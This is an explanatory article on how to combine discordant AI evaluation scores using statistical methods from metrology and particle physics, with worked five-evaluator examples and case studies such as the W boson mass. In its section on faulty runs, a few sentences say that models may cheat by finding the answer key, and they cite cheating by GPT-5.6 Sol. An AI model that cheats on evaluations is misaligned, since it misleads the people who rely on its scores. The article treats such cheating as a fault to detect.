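In the five-evaluator example, χ² is 83.3, Σwᵢ is 1.444 and Σwᵢ² is 1.049. The estimate of τ² is therefore 79.3/0.718, or 110.5, and τ is about 10.5 points. The consensus value is 58.2 ± 4.9, compared with 66.0 ± 3.8 from the scale factor.

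The average moves because E loses most of its extra weight. E's stated variance is 1 and the others' is 9, so E originally had nine times the weight of any other evaluator. Adding 110.5 to each variance gives 111.5 for E and 119.5 for the others, so E now has only 1.07 times the weight of any other evaluator. Its share of the total weight falls from 69% to 21%.

Adding τ² and multiplying by the Birge ratio give the same answer when all the stated uncertainties are equal. The choice between them matters when one evaluator has run far more tests than the rest.

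### What a sixth evaluator might find

Suppose that a sixth evaluator tests the model with its own set-up. Its true result, the score it would get if its random errors averaged out, is μ plus its own effect. The standard uncertainty of a prediction for that result is

√( u(μ)² + τ² ) = √( 4.9² + 10.5² ) = 11.6 points.

A 95% range extends 1.96 times as far, or 23 points either way, from about 35% to 81%. This treats τ as known, although it was estimated from five results. Using Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom to allow roughly for this widens the range to 32 points either way.

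Adding evaluators would not narrow the prediction much. With 20 evaluators as precise as A to D and the same τ, the uncertainty of the consensus value would fall to 2.4 points, but the uncertainty of the prediction would still be 10.8 points.

A decision about precautions may depend more on the prediction for a new set-up than on the mean, because someone who misuses a model will have one particular set-up rather than the average of five. If the capability threshold were 70%, the probability of exceeding it would be under 1% for the consensus value but about 15% for a new set-up's true result.

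*Interlaboratory consensus building* (Mana, 2021) found a similar difference in a comparison of eleven institutes' measurements of the radioactivity of iron-59. The 95% interval for the consensus value was 64 kilobecquerels wide. The interval for NIST's next result was 653 kilobecquerels wide, nearly three times what NIST's stated uncertainty implied.

### The NIST Consensus Builder and Bayesian models

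The NIST Consensus Builder is a web application that offers three ways to calculate a consensus value, including the DerSimonian–Laird procedure and a Bayesian version of the same model. The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution for τ, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. This gives a range of plausible values for τ, and the uncertainty of the consensus value takes that range into account. The Bayesian version can also allow for laboratories having estimated their own uncertainties from limited data.

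The remaining method, the linear pool, repeatedly picks a laboratory at random and draws a value from that laboratory's distribution. The resulting uncertainty reflects the whole spread of opinion among the laboratories, so it doesn't shrink as more laboratories take part.

Koepke and Possolo compare the methods on seven institutes' measurements of cholesterol in human serum. The DerSimonian–Laird method gives 1.7294 ± 0.0047 milligrams per gram, the Bayesian method gives 1.7291 ± 0.0055, and the linear pool gives 1.7332 ± 0.0222. The dark uncertainty is about 0.010, which is larger than the uncertainty stated by six of the seven institutes.

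The choice of method matters more for the five evaluators. The table shows the probability each method gives that the value exceeds a 60% threshold.

| Method | Result (%) | E's share of the weight | Probability of exceeding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 66.0 ± 0.8 | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| Weighted average with scale factor | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 69% | 94% |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 58.2 ± 4.9 | 21% | 35% |
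| Linear pool with equal weights | 58.0 ± 7.3 | 20% | 27% |

The replacement for the scale factor that Erler and Ferro-Hernandez propose is a Bayesian random-effects model. Their prior for τ² is proportional to

Π (uᵢ² + τ²)^(−α/2N),

where the product runs over the N experiments. A large α expresses a strong belief that the experiments have no unknown errors, while α = 0 makes every value of τ² equally plausible. With many equally precise results, the model gives the same widening as the scale factor.

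For the neutron lifetime, the scale factor gives 879.7 ± 0.8 seconds. With α = 6, Erler and Ferro-Hernandez get 880.5 seconds, with an uncertainty of about +1.0/−0.8. The value rises because the most precise experiments, which trap neutrons and find shorter lifetimes, get less weight. They consider it a drawback that the model penalises precise experiments more than others.

The method also handles results that arrive in batches. A physicist can combine some experiments first, use the joint distribution of μ and τ as the prior for the rest, and get the same answer as from combining them all at once. By contrast, applying the scale factor to a subset and then to the whole generally changes the average. Being able to add results in batches without changing the answer would help with AI models, whose scores often come out over several months.

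### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

AISI has built similar models for its own data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework with several levels. Repeated attempts belong to a question, questions to a subdomain such as one benchmark, and subdomains to a domain such as coding. The AI model being tested forms the top level. The framework uses partial pooling, which treats the members of a level as draws from a shared distribution, so an estimate based on little data moves towards the average of its group.

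In one analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because five-sixths of them tested reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains, with an interval that spanned both. Having more questions did not give reasoning more weight in this estimate, much as having made more attempts did not give E more weight.

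AISI collected all of this data itself, so the published examples have no level for evaluators. Adding one would turn the framework into a random-effects model like the ones NIST uses, but one that could use individual answers as well as final scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A random-effects model needs results that refer to the same measurand. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from different benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced its equation:

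expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) ).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so these two scores imply the same capability.

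Most models have not been run on most of the benchmarks. The original fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method fits only the scores that exist and compares models through chains of shared benchmarks. Epoch AI now fits the equation with Bayesian methods, which also give each model a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information.

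Leaving scores missing is harmless only if they would have been close to the equation's predictions, but developers may publish only their favourable results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and partly offsets it with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome.

Missing scores also affect how much each benchmark counts. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) examined a collection of developer-reported scores that covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Listing some benchmarks more than once moved models by an average of 1.95 places in a ranking that weighted every listing equally. Giving less weight to similar benchmarks cut this to 0.63 places, but that benefit could reverse when models had scores for different tests within a group of similar ones.

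The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This has some support, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. But the departures from the curve aren't all random. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the equation to four skills, because most people score very well on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

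The choice of benchmarks matters too. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to make a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*).

The index has no term for evaluators. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that when a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest. This suits an estimate of the model's best performance, but it discards the evidence about how much settings affect scores.

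The same equation could reconcile evaluators' results if we treated each evaluator's version of a test as a separate benchmark. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's versions of SWE-bench Verified would each have their own difficulty and slope, and a weaker scaffold would show up as a harder test. The two evaluators would need to have tested several of the same models. The method would give misleading results where a scaffold helps some models and hinders others, since the equation has no term for that interaction.

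### Whether evaluators are interchangeable

A random-effects model assumes that evaluators are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect one evaluator's offset to be higher than another's. Koepke and Possolo add that laboratories should be selected and characterised well enough to justify believing that their results centre on the true value.

The five evaluators fail this test because anyone who knew that E had used a larger compute budget would have expected E to report a higher score. Real evaluators also have recognisable tendencies. For example, CAISI reports relatively low scores on SWE-bench Verified.

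The scores also fit the model poorly. If evaluators varied with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, four of them would agree as closely as A to D do only about 2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because A to D were chosen as the four closest results after seeing the data. Still, the scores fit two groups with different budgets better than they fit one bell curve.

Without exchangeability, the consensus value depends on which evaluators took part. The 58.2% consensus comes from five evaluators, only one of whom, E, used a large budget. If more of them had used E's budget, the consensus would probably have been higher for the same AI model.

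More elaborate methods can make this worse by moving the estimate toward the majority. In a simulated example, Erler and Ferro-Hernandez combine ten ordinary results with one precise result that disagrees with them. Their average lies closer to the ten, which they defend by arguing that ten experiments are unlikely to all err in the same direction. That argument doesn't apply to E's disagreement with A to D, which all used smaller budgets than E and may all have scored too low for that reason.

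Mana's method weighs every possible division of the results into those with correct uncertainties and those with understated ones. For the five evaluators, it is more than a thousand times as probable under this method that only E understated its uncertainty as that A to D all did and E didn't. These odds assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, so they are no evidence against E if the other four shared a limitation.

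Exchangeability is easier to defend among evaluators with similar budgets and scaffolds, because their remaining differences, such as prompt wording, do not obviously push results up or down. A random-effects model could then describe the variation within that group.

### When there are only a few evaluators

An AI model usually has between two and five independent results on the same test, which is too few to estimate τ precisely. For the five evaluators, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 4 to 22 points. The best estimate also depends on the formula. An alternative to the DerSimonian–Laird estimator is to raise τ until χ², recalculated with the new weights, equals N − 1, which gives a τ of 7.4 points and a consensus of 58.4 ± 3.5.

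Two results on their own are too few to estimate the variation between evaluators reliably. For OpenAI's and Epoch AI's conflicting scores for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ is 5.5 points, but the 95% interval extends from 1.7 to 187 points on a 100-point scale. With α = 0, the model of Erler and Ferro-Hernandez has no valid answer for three or fewer results, because the probabilities of extreme values of μ don't add up to a finite total.

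The usual reply is to use an informative prior. Set-up differences contributed 3.3 points to the earlier coding budget, so someone might choose a half-normal prior for τ with a scale of 5 points, which gives about a 95% chance that τ is below 10. This table compares the results for the five evaluators under that prior and under a flat prior, which treats all values of τ as equally likely.

| Prior for τ | Median estimate of τ | 95% interval for τ |
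|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 points | 5 to 34 points |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 7 points | 4 to 12 points |

With the half-normal prior, the consensus is 58.5 ± 3.6. The data largely determine the lower end of the interval for τ, but the upper end comes mostly from the prior. A prediction for a sixth evaluator therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how much evaluators can differ. A prior at least makes that judgement explicit, so others can challenge it.

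A badly chosen prior can make predictions too confident. In the HiBayES analysis of coding and reasoning, the prior for the variation between domains had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%, but the two domains differed by 37 points. Thousands of questions kept the estimates for those domains accurate, but a prediction for a new domain would rely on the estimated variation, which this prior pulls down.

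Past evaluations are a better basis for a prior than intuition. If several evaluators have tested ten earlier models, the differences between their scores show how large τ usually is. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of one analysis as the prior for the next.

### When the cause of the variation is known

A difference in compute budget has a known direction, so it doesn't belong in τ with unexplained variation. The solution is to add the budget to the model as a variable:

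xᵢ = μ + βzᵢ + λᵢ + εᵢ.

Here zᵢ is 1 for an evaluator with the larger budget and 0 for the others, and β is the effect of the larger budget. The five evaluators' results then give 54.8 ± 1.5 for the smaller budget and a β of 16.3 ± 1.8 points, with an estimated τ of zero. These estimates show how well the model does with each budget, which the consensus of 58.2% did not.

Physicists have made a similar change. *Solar fusion III* (2024), a review of nuclear reactions in stars, combines data sets that disagreed mainly in their absolute scale. The previous review had inflated the errors by a common factor. The new one gives each data set its own scaling factor and lets the data sets constrain one another.

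HiBayES can also include such variables. AISI ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, and analysed 11,650 attempts with reasoning effort as a variable. The statistical model that included reasoning effort predicted the data better than one without it. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks. An estimate of β from one AI model may therefore be wrong for another, so anyone who reuses it should widen its uncertainty.

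Five scores are too few to estimate the effects of many variables. E is the only evaluator with a large budget, so β also includes the effect of anything else unusual about E, such as a better scaffold. The uncertainty of 1.8 points also assumes that τ is zero, but the four results from A to D don't rule out a τ of up to about 9 points, which would make β uncertain by about 10 points.

Repeating E's evaluation with the budget that A to D used would help more than applying another formula. A score near 55% would show that the budget explains the gap, while a score near 71% would mean that the cause lies elsewhere in E's set-up.

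## When a discordant result may be excluded

If evaluator E can't repeat its test, someone combining the five scores may want to leave E out. The weighted average of all five is 66.0 ± 0.8%, above a 60% threshold, but the other four average 54.8 ± 1.5%, well below it. Leaving E out would reverse the decision, so the criteria for excluding a result matter.

### Faults and distance

CCQM, the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, defines an outlier as a result unexpectedly far from most of the others, given the stated uncertainties. The definition appears in its guide to comparisons between national institutes, *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013). (A KCRV is the reference value of such a comparison.) An outlier is not necessarily wrong, since a correct value can look odd among poorer measurements. CCQM has a separate category,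 "identifiably erroneous", for results with a demonstrated error in the procedure or reporting and for results the laboratory has withdrawn.

The international Consultative Committee for Thermometry, CCT (2026), allows organisers to exclude a result only for a measurement fault or another substantive reason, which they must document, and not merely because it is far from the others. Its examples include an incorrect calibration, a notable departure from the agreed protocol, and a calibration that depends on another participant's. If a statistical test flags a result, the organisers can ask the laboratory to check its work, but the result stays in unless someone finds a reason to exclude it. Excluded laboratories still appear in the published tables, with their distance from the reference value. NIST gives similar advice to users of its Decision Tree, a web tool for analysing comparisons between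 laboratories.

The Particle Data Group is more permissive. It may leave out a measurement for any of these reasons:

- Later results supersede or include it.
- It has no stated error.
- It involves assumptions that the group questions.
- It has a weak signal, low statistical significance or otherwise poorer quality than other data.
- It isn't independent of other results.
- It is an upper or lower limit, and a stronger limit exists.
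- It comes from a preprint or a conference report.
- It clearly conflicts with results that seem more reliable.

Only the last reason concerns disagreement. The group usually states how it decided which results were more reliable, and admits that the criterion is sometimes "quite subjective". Several of the other reasons apply directly to AI scores. For example, a score may be published without the number of tasks, or two scores may be calculated from the same runs.

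### When the majority is wrong

The Particle Data Group also warns that it is "not infrequent" for the main body of data to be the part that is wrong. Its evidence comes from Taylor's *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data* (1982), which reviews three adjustments of the physical constants, two of which Taylor had worked on. In each one, physicists had discarded data mainly because it disagreed with the rest, and later measurements indicated that they had very probably discarded the wrong data.

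In 1963, physicists setting recommended values for the fundamental constants dropped a value of the fine-structure constant derived from hydrogen and kept one derived from deuterium. A new method supported the hydrogen value in 1967, and the recommended value moved by more than four combined standard deviations. In 1969, they dropped two high values of the proton's magnetic moment and kept three lower ones. Later experiments favoured the high values, and the recommended value moved by nearly four standard deviations. In the 1973 adjustment, they left out two values of the Faraday constant, which relates electric charge to amount of substance, and new measurements later supported those two values.

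Taylor notes that every case had some additional evidence against the discarded data. So finding a reason to doubt an outlier after seeing that it is an outlier does little to prevent excluding the wrong result.

A group at the Mendeleyev Institute of Metrology in the Soviet Union proposed keeping all the data and increasing the uncertainties, especially those of the discrepant values. Taylor replied that keeping a discrepant result brings the average closer to the truth only if that result is right. He compared 13 procedures, found that none was clearly best, and concluded that a reviewer who knows the experiments should judge how reliable they are.

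The 1986 adjustment still deleted 13 observations, mostly because they hardly affected the result. According to Europhysics News (1987), 11 had very low weight, and the other two were older, had low weight and were somewhat discrepant. Leaving out E is a much bigger step because E has 69% of the weight in the five-evaluator average.

### The largest consistent subset, the median and down-weighting

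Statisticians have tried to make the treatment of outliers less subjective. In *The evaluation of key comparison data*, Cox (2007) starts with the weighted average of all the results and tests whether they are consistent with it. If they aren't, he looks for the largest consistent subset, which is the largest group of results that agree with their own weighted average. If several subsets are equally large, he takes the one with the smallest χ².

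With four results, χ² has to be below 7.8 to pass at the 5% level. Evaluators A to D have a χ² of 2.1. Every group of four that includes E has a χ² of at least 59, so the largest consistent subset is A to D. Toman and Possolo, in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, object to eliminating participants in this way and propose a model that keeps everyone's data.

The median, or middle score, is 55% and would still be 55% if E had reported 100%. The usual way to estimate its uncertainty starts with the median distance of the scores from 55%, which is 3 points. Multiplying by 1.48 converts this to a standard deviation, and multiplying by 1.25/√5 gives an uncertainty of 2.5 points. The factor of 1.25 accounts for the median being less precise than the mean when data are normally distributed. CCQM cautions that this method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are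 fewer than ten results. The median also does not use the stated uncertainties.

Down-weighting keeps every result but reduces the influence of distant ones. Mana does this by assuming that a stated uncertainty u may be only a lower limit on the real one. The probability density of a result x, when the true value is μ, is then

L(x) = u(1 − e^(−(x−μ)²/2u²)) / (√(2π)(x − μ)²).

Far from μ, this falls as 1/(x − μ)², much more slowly than a bell curve. In an ordinary weighted average, a result pulls the estimate with strength (x − μ)/u², which grows with distance. With Mana's distribution, the pull of a distant result is about 2/(x − μ), so it weakens as the result gets further from μ. If μ is near 56%, E's pull is more than a hundred times weaker than in the weighted average.

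The table applies each method to the five evaluators, with the down-weighting formula applied to all five scores.

| Method | Result (%) | Probability of exceeding 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all five | 66.0 ± 0.8 | Over 99.9% |
| Largest consistent subset (A to D) | 54.8 ± 1.5 | Under 0.1% |
| Median | 55.0 ± 2.5 | 2% |
| Down-weighting | 55.7 ± 2.8 | 6% |

The last three rows agree because all of these methods side with the majority. If the majority is wrong, so are they.

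CCQM allows automatic rejection of outliers, but only at a confidence level of 99% or above, and for no more than 20% of the results. At lower levels, a test rejects many valid results and makes the uncertainty of the average too small. Repeated rejection can also hide a real inconsistency. E is one of five results, so rejecting it would exactly meet the 20% limit. With fewer than seven results, the committee normally advises against robust methods such as down-weighting, unless there is evidence that they work on such small sets.

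### Why the other four agree so well

A to D agree with one another (χ² = 2.1 on 3 degrees of freedom), but they could still all be wrong.

But leaving out a result never raises χ². If result i has a share wᵢ of the weight, removing it lowers χ² by exactly

(xᵢ − x̄)² / ( uᵢ²(1 − wᵢ) ).

Removing E lowers χ² by 25/0.308, or 81.2, from 83.3 to 2.1. Repeatedly removing the result that lowers χ² the most will eventually leave a set that agrees, whatever caused the disagreement.

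χ² also can't reveal an error that all four evaluators share. Suppose that their small compute budgets lowered each score by 16 points. Adding 16 points to each would raise their average to 70.8%, almost the same as E's 71%, and χ² for the four would still be 2.1. Their agreement is equally good whether they are all right or all 16 points too low. Even for errors that differ between evaluators, the test is weak with only four results.

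### The mass of the W boson

Physicists recently excluded a very precise measurement from an average mainly because it disagreed with the others. It was a measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. According to *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026), all measurements of this mass agreed well until April 2022, when CDF, an experiment at the American Tevatron collider, published a value of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of particle mass). This value was significantly higher than the average of all earlier results, and more precise.

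*Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023) reports an investigation by a working group with experts from all the hadron-collider experiments, including CDF. The group first adjusted the results to a common theoretical description, because the experiments had used different ones. Updating the theory while keeping CDF's own assumptions about the proton's structure moved the CDF value by less than 2 MeV, so it didn't explain the gap. The group then combined all the results and repeated the combination with each one left out in turn.

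| Left out | Average mass (MeV) | Probability of a χ² at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,394.6 ± 11.5 | 0.5% |
| LEP | 80,397.1 ± 12.3 | 0.2% |
| D0 | 80,397.1 ± 11.6 | 1.9% |
| ATLAS | 80,405.0 ± 13.2 | 0.5% |
| LHCb | 80,402.6 ± 12.4 | 0.7% |
| CDF | 80,369.2 ± 13.3 | 91% |

The results agreed only when CDF's was left out. It was 3.6 standard deviations from the average of the others, or up to 5.2 under different assumptions about the proton.

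The group considered multiplying all the uncertainties by a scale factor, which would have given an uncertainty of about 22 MeV. It thought this inappropriate because it was "an unlikely scenario" that these experiments had all underestimated their uncertainties. It called the average of all the results disfavoured but didn't declare CDF wrong, and it asked for further measurements or studies.

Including or excluding CDF affected how well the average agreed with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The theory's current prediction for the mass is 80,357 ± 6 MeV. The 2023 average is 2.9 standard uncertainties above this with CDF and 0.8 without it. Physicists measure the mass partly to test the theory, so agreement with it could not be a reason to leave CDF out.

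ATLAS later refined its value to 80,366.5 ± 15.9 MeV, and CMS, which had not measured the mass before, got 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV. The CMS result is nearly as precise as CDF's and provides a check on the earlier choice. If the errors are independent, the CMS value lies 0.5 standard uncertainties from the 2023 average without CDF and 2.3 from the average with CDF.

In May 2026 the working group updated its analysis and found a probability of compatibility of 0.06% with CDF and 96.9% without. Grünewald and colleagues adopt the value without CDF, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, as the world average. The Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) lists the new combination among the year's main changes. The published plot still shows CDF's value beside the average, with a note that the average excludes it.

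Grünewald and colleagues keep all three results in a milder disagreement about the W boson's width, a quantity related to its lifetime. The results have a 5.3% probability of compatibility, so the group multiplies the uncertainty of their average by 1.7.

### Faulty runs and strong elicitation

The strongest reason to exclude a result is an identifiable fault. A broken environment may make a task impossible, or the harness may score a failed request to the model's provider as a wrong answer. The model may also cheat, for example by finding the answer key. A score that includes many such runs doesn't measure what the evaluator intended. Cheating alone can greatly change a result, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

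Such faults often affect only some attempts, so an evaluator may not need to discard the whole result. Suppose 10% of A's attempts ended in a failed request that the harness scored as a wrong answer. Dropping those attempts would raise A's score from 52% to 52/0.9, or 57.8%. This is the right correction if requests fail at random. But long tasks need more requests and so have more chances to fail, and if they are also harder, the remaining attempts will be easier than the full set. Rerunning the failed attempts avoids this problem.

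A high score may come from the only evaluator who elicited the model's ability properly, which is a reason not to exclude it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 25 points higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning. If four evaluators had used software that discarded the reasoning and only one had preserved it, a search for the largest consistent subset would probably have excluded the higher score, even though really solving a task shows that the model can do it, however many other evaluators saw it fail.

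A majority is also weaker evidence here than in particle physics. The experiments that disagree with CDF use different detectors at several colliders, whereas AI evaluators may all choose the same simple scaffold or all lack the money for long runs.

### Excluding on evidence from transcripts and logs

The metrologists' rules and Taylor's history support a fairly strict standard for AI evaluations. A result should be excluded only if transcripts (records of what the model read, wrote and did) or technical logs show a fault that meets criteria set beforehand. Whoever combines the results should then publish the average with and without the excluded result.

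CCT advises setting the principles for excluding results in a comparison's protocol, before anyone measures. It advises choosing the averaging formula after the results are in, because the formula has to suit the data. AI evaluators could also agree beforehand to rerun every attempt that ended in a provider error, to count cheating as failure, and to drop any task that a reference solution can't pass.

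Reviewers should apply these criteria to every evaluator, because they will miss any faults in the runs of A to D if they read only E's transcripts. They should check those runs for exhausted budgets and crashed tools as carefully as they check E's for cheating, preferably without knowing the scores.

In the five-evaluator example, E's uncertainty of 1 point implies about 2,060 independent attempts. If the model passed 330 of them by cheating, counting those as failures would lower E's score to 55%, and the conflict would disappear. If instead many of the failed attempts in A to D's evaluations ran out of tokens, those four scores would measure the model's performance under a tight token budget and would be no evidence against E's result.

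If the reviewers find no fault on either side, E stays in the average, because a larger compute budget isn't a fault. The averages with and without E are still worth publishing. With the scale factor, they are 66.0 ± 3.8 and 54.8 ± 1.5, on opposite sides of the 60% threshold, so readers can see that the decision depends on a single evaluator.

This test will sometimes keep a bad result. The published reason for leaving CDF out of the average is its poor compatibility with the other measurements, not an identified mistake, so a strict rule would have kept it in. A transcript also doesn't show whether a better prompt would have worked, and reviewers can miss cheating. Excluding a result only because it is far from the others becomes more reasonable when new, independent results keep agreeing with the others, as the CMS measurement did. For E, that would mean several more evaluators using the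 same large budget with their own scaffolds and scoring near 55%.

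## Errors that evaluators share

Suppose four more evaluators repeat E's test with a large compute budget and all get scores near 71%. How much their agreement supports E's result depends on what the five set-ups have in common. If they all used the same grader and it passed too many wrong answers, all five scores would be too high.

### How much agreement is worth

Say that N results each have a standard uncertainty u, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is Nu² plus ρu² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

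u(mean)² = u²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

With five results and ρ = 0.5, the mean has a variance of 0.6u², so its uncertainty is 0.77u. If the five results were independent, the uncertainty would be 0.45u. The table gives the uncertainty of the mean, as a multiple of u, for other cases.

| Correlation ρ | 2 results | 5 results | 20 results | Unlimited results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
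| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Adding evaluators eventually stops reducing the uncertainty of the mean because part of the error is the same in every result. If each result has an independent error with standard deviation s and all results share an error with standard deviation c, the variance of the mean of N results is s²/N + c². A larger N shrinks only the first term.

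Shared errors affect which extra evaluation is worth running. With five results and ρ = 0.5, a sixth of the same kind lowers the uncertainty from 0.77u to 0.76u. A sixth result that is just as precise but shares no errors with the others lowers it to 0.61u, which is lower than any number of additional results of the same kind could bring it.

Shared errors also make results look more consistent than they should. If five evaluators state their uncertainties correctly and ρ is 0.5, χ² averages 2 instead of 4, so a Birge ratio well below 1 can be a sign of correlation. If the evaluators leave the shared error out of their stated uncertainties, the ratio doesn't show the correlation.

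### When the size of the shared error is known

The Particle Data Group usually leaves correlations out of its averages and tries to choose data that reduce them. It makes an exception for a set of results that have the same systematic error Δ as well as errors σᵢ of their own. The simplest method is to average the results using σᵢ alone and then add Δ to the uncertainty in quadrature. The group gets the same answer by giving each result a modified systematic error,

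Δᵢ = σᵢΔ √( Σ(1/σⱼ²) ),

and then averaging the results as if they were independent, each with an uncertainty of √(σᵢ² + Δᵢ²). Every variance grows by the same factor, so the results keep their relative weights, and the variance of the average comes out as 1/Σ(1/σⱼ²) + Δ². The advantage of the second method is that the modified results can go into an average with other data that don't share the error.

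In the five-evaluator example, suppose that A to D all used one grader model, which contributes a shared error of 3 points, while E paid people to grade the answers. Each Δᵢ is then 3 × 3 × √(4/9), or 6 points. The average of A to D stays at 54.8%, but its standard uncertainty rises from 1.5 to 3.4 points, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. E's weight in the average of all five rises from 69% to 92%, which raises that average from 66.0% to 69.7%. The gap between E and the other four shrinks from 9.0 to 4.6 standard uncertainties, so they still conflict.

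The method requires a measured value of Δ. An evaluator that also knows the direction of a grader's bias should first correct the scores, then use the uncertainty of the correction as Δ.

### Results that follow earlier results

Knowing what others have found can also lead people to share an error. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with better, later values. The stated uncertainties were consistently too small. They likened this to the overconfidence psychologists find when people give a range for a quantity they aren't sure of.

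In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light, and several measurements from the years before agreed with it. The value accepted today is 299,792.458, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated margin.

Birge later described how such clusters can form. A new precision experiment often starts with results far from the accepted value because the apparatus has faults. The physicist looks for the faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, then stops. Any remaining faults go unnoticed because the result looks right. The experimenters' results are then no longer independent, even though each experimenter may be careful and honest.

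### Repeating a measurement of gravity

Physicists at NIST took precautions against this when they measured the gravitational constant, G. Measured values of G disagree so badly that CODATA multiplies their uncertainties by 3.9. One of the highest values, 6.67554 ± 0.00016 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. The NIST team decided to repeat the BIPM experiment because, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, it did not want to simply add another data point from an entirely new approach.

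BIPM sent its torsion balance to NIST in 2016. In the balance, four heavy cylinders on a carousel attract four lighter ones on a disc, which hangs from a thin metal ribbon. The physicists measured the attraction in two ways, from how far the ribbon twisted and from the voltage needed to stop it twisting. They kept BIPM's procedure but replaced the disc, rewrote the control software and ran the experiment with sapphire masses as well as copper ones, as Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* describes.

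Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses, according to NIST. Abbott sealed the number in an envelope. Without it, Schlamminger couldn't tell what value of G his data implied. According to Hunt in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, the secrecy also kept Schlamminger from stopping the study too soon, the mistake Birge described. Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

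Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues published the result in *Metrologia* in April 2026, in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*. They call it the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. The published value is 6.67387 ± 0.00038, according to Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure*, although an abstract on NIST's website gives slightly different figures. The published value is about 0.025% below the French value, though NIST's announcement puts the gap at 0.0235%.

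The two results came from one balance, so an error built into the balance would raise or lower both and cancel out of the difference. The gap would be about four times its standard uncertainty if the errors were independent, and about five times if their correlation were 0.5.

The team also found an effect that no one had described before: a tiny temperature difference makes the gas left in the vacuum chamber twist the balance slightly. Schlamminger told The Debrief (*Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*) that BIPM's uncertainty budget didn't include this effect, but that it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, puts the torque from the gas at about 1.4 piconewton metres. The torque from the copper masses is about 31,200 piconewton metres, so the effect would change the measured value of G by about 45 parts per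 million, compared with a gap of 250. Nobody knows how large the effect was in France, because there is little information about the temperatures and vacuum pressure there.

NIST's stated uncertainty is more than twice BIPM's, even though the instrument is the same. *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (Siegel, 2026) quotes the NIST team as saying it accounted for systematic limits more completely. Its uncertainty includes dark uncertainty, estimated from the scatter among its own data sets. BIPM's smaller figure was probably too optimistic, as Henrion and Fischhoff would have predicted.

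### Repeating a method or changing it

If NIST had reproduced the French value, many physicists would have taken it as confirmation, although both results could have contained the same error from the balance. The disagreement is easier to learn from because the two experiments shared a design, so the cause must lie in something that differed between them, such as the temperature, the vacuum, the replaced parts or the measurement of distances. A one-micron error in a distance can shift G by more than a dozen parts per million. When two different methods disagree, the list of possible causes is much longer.

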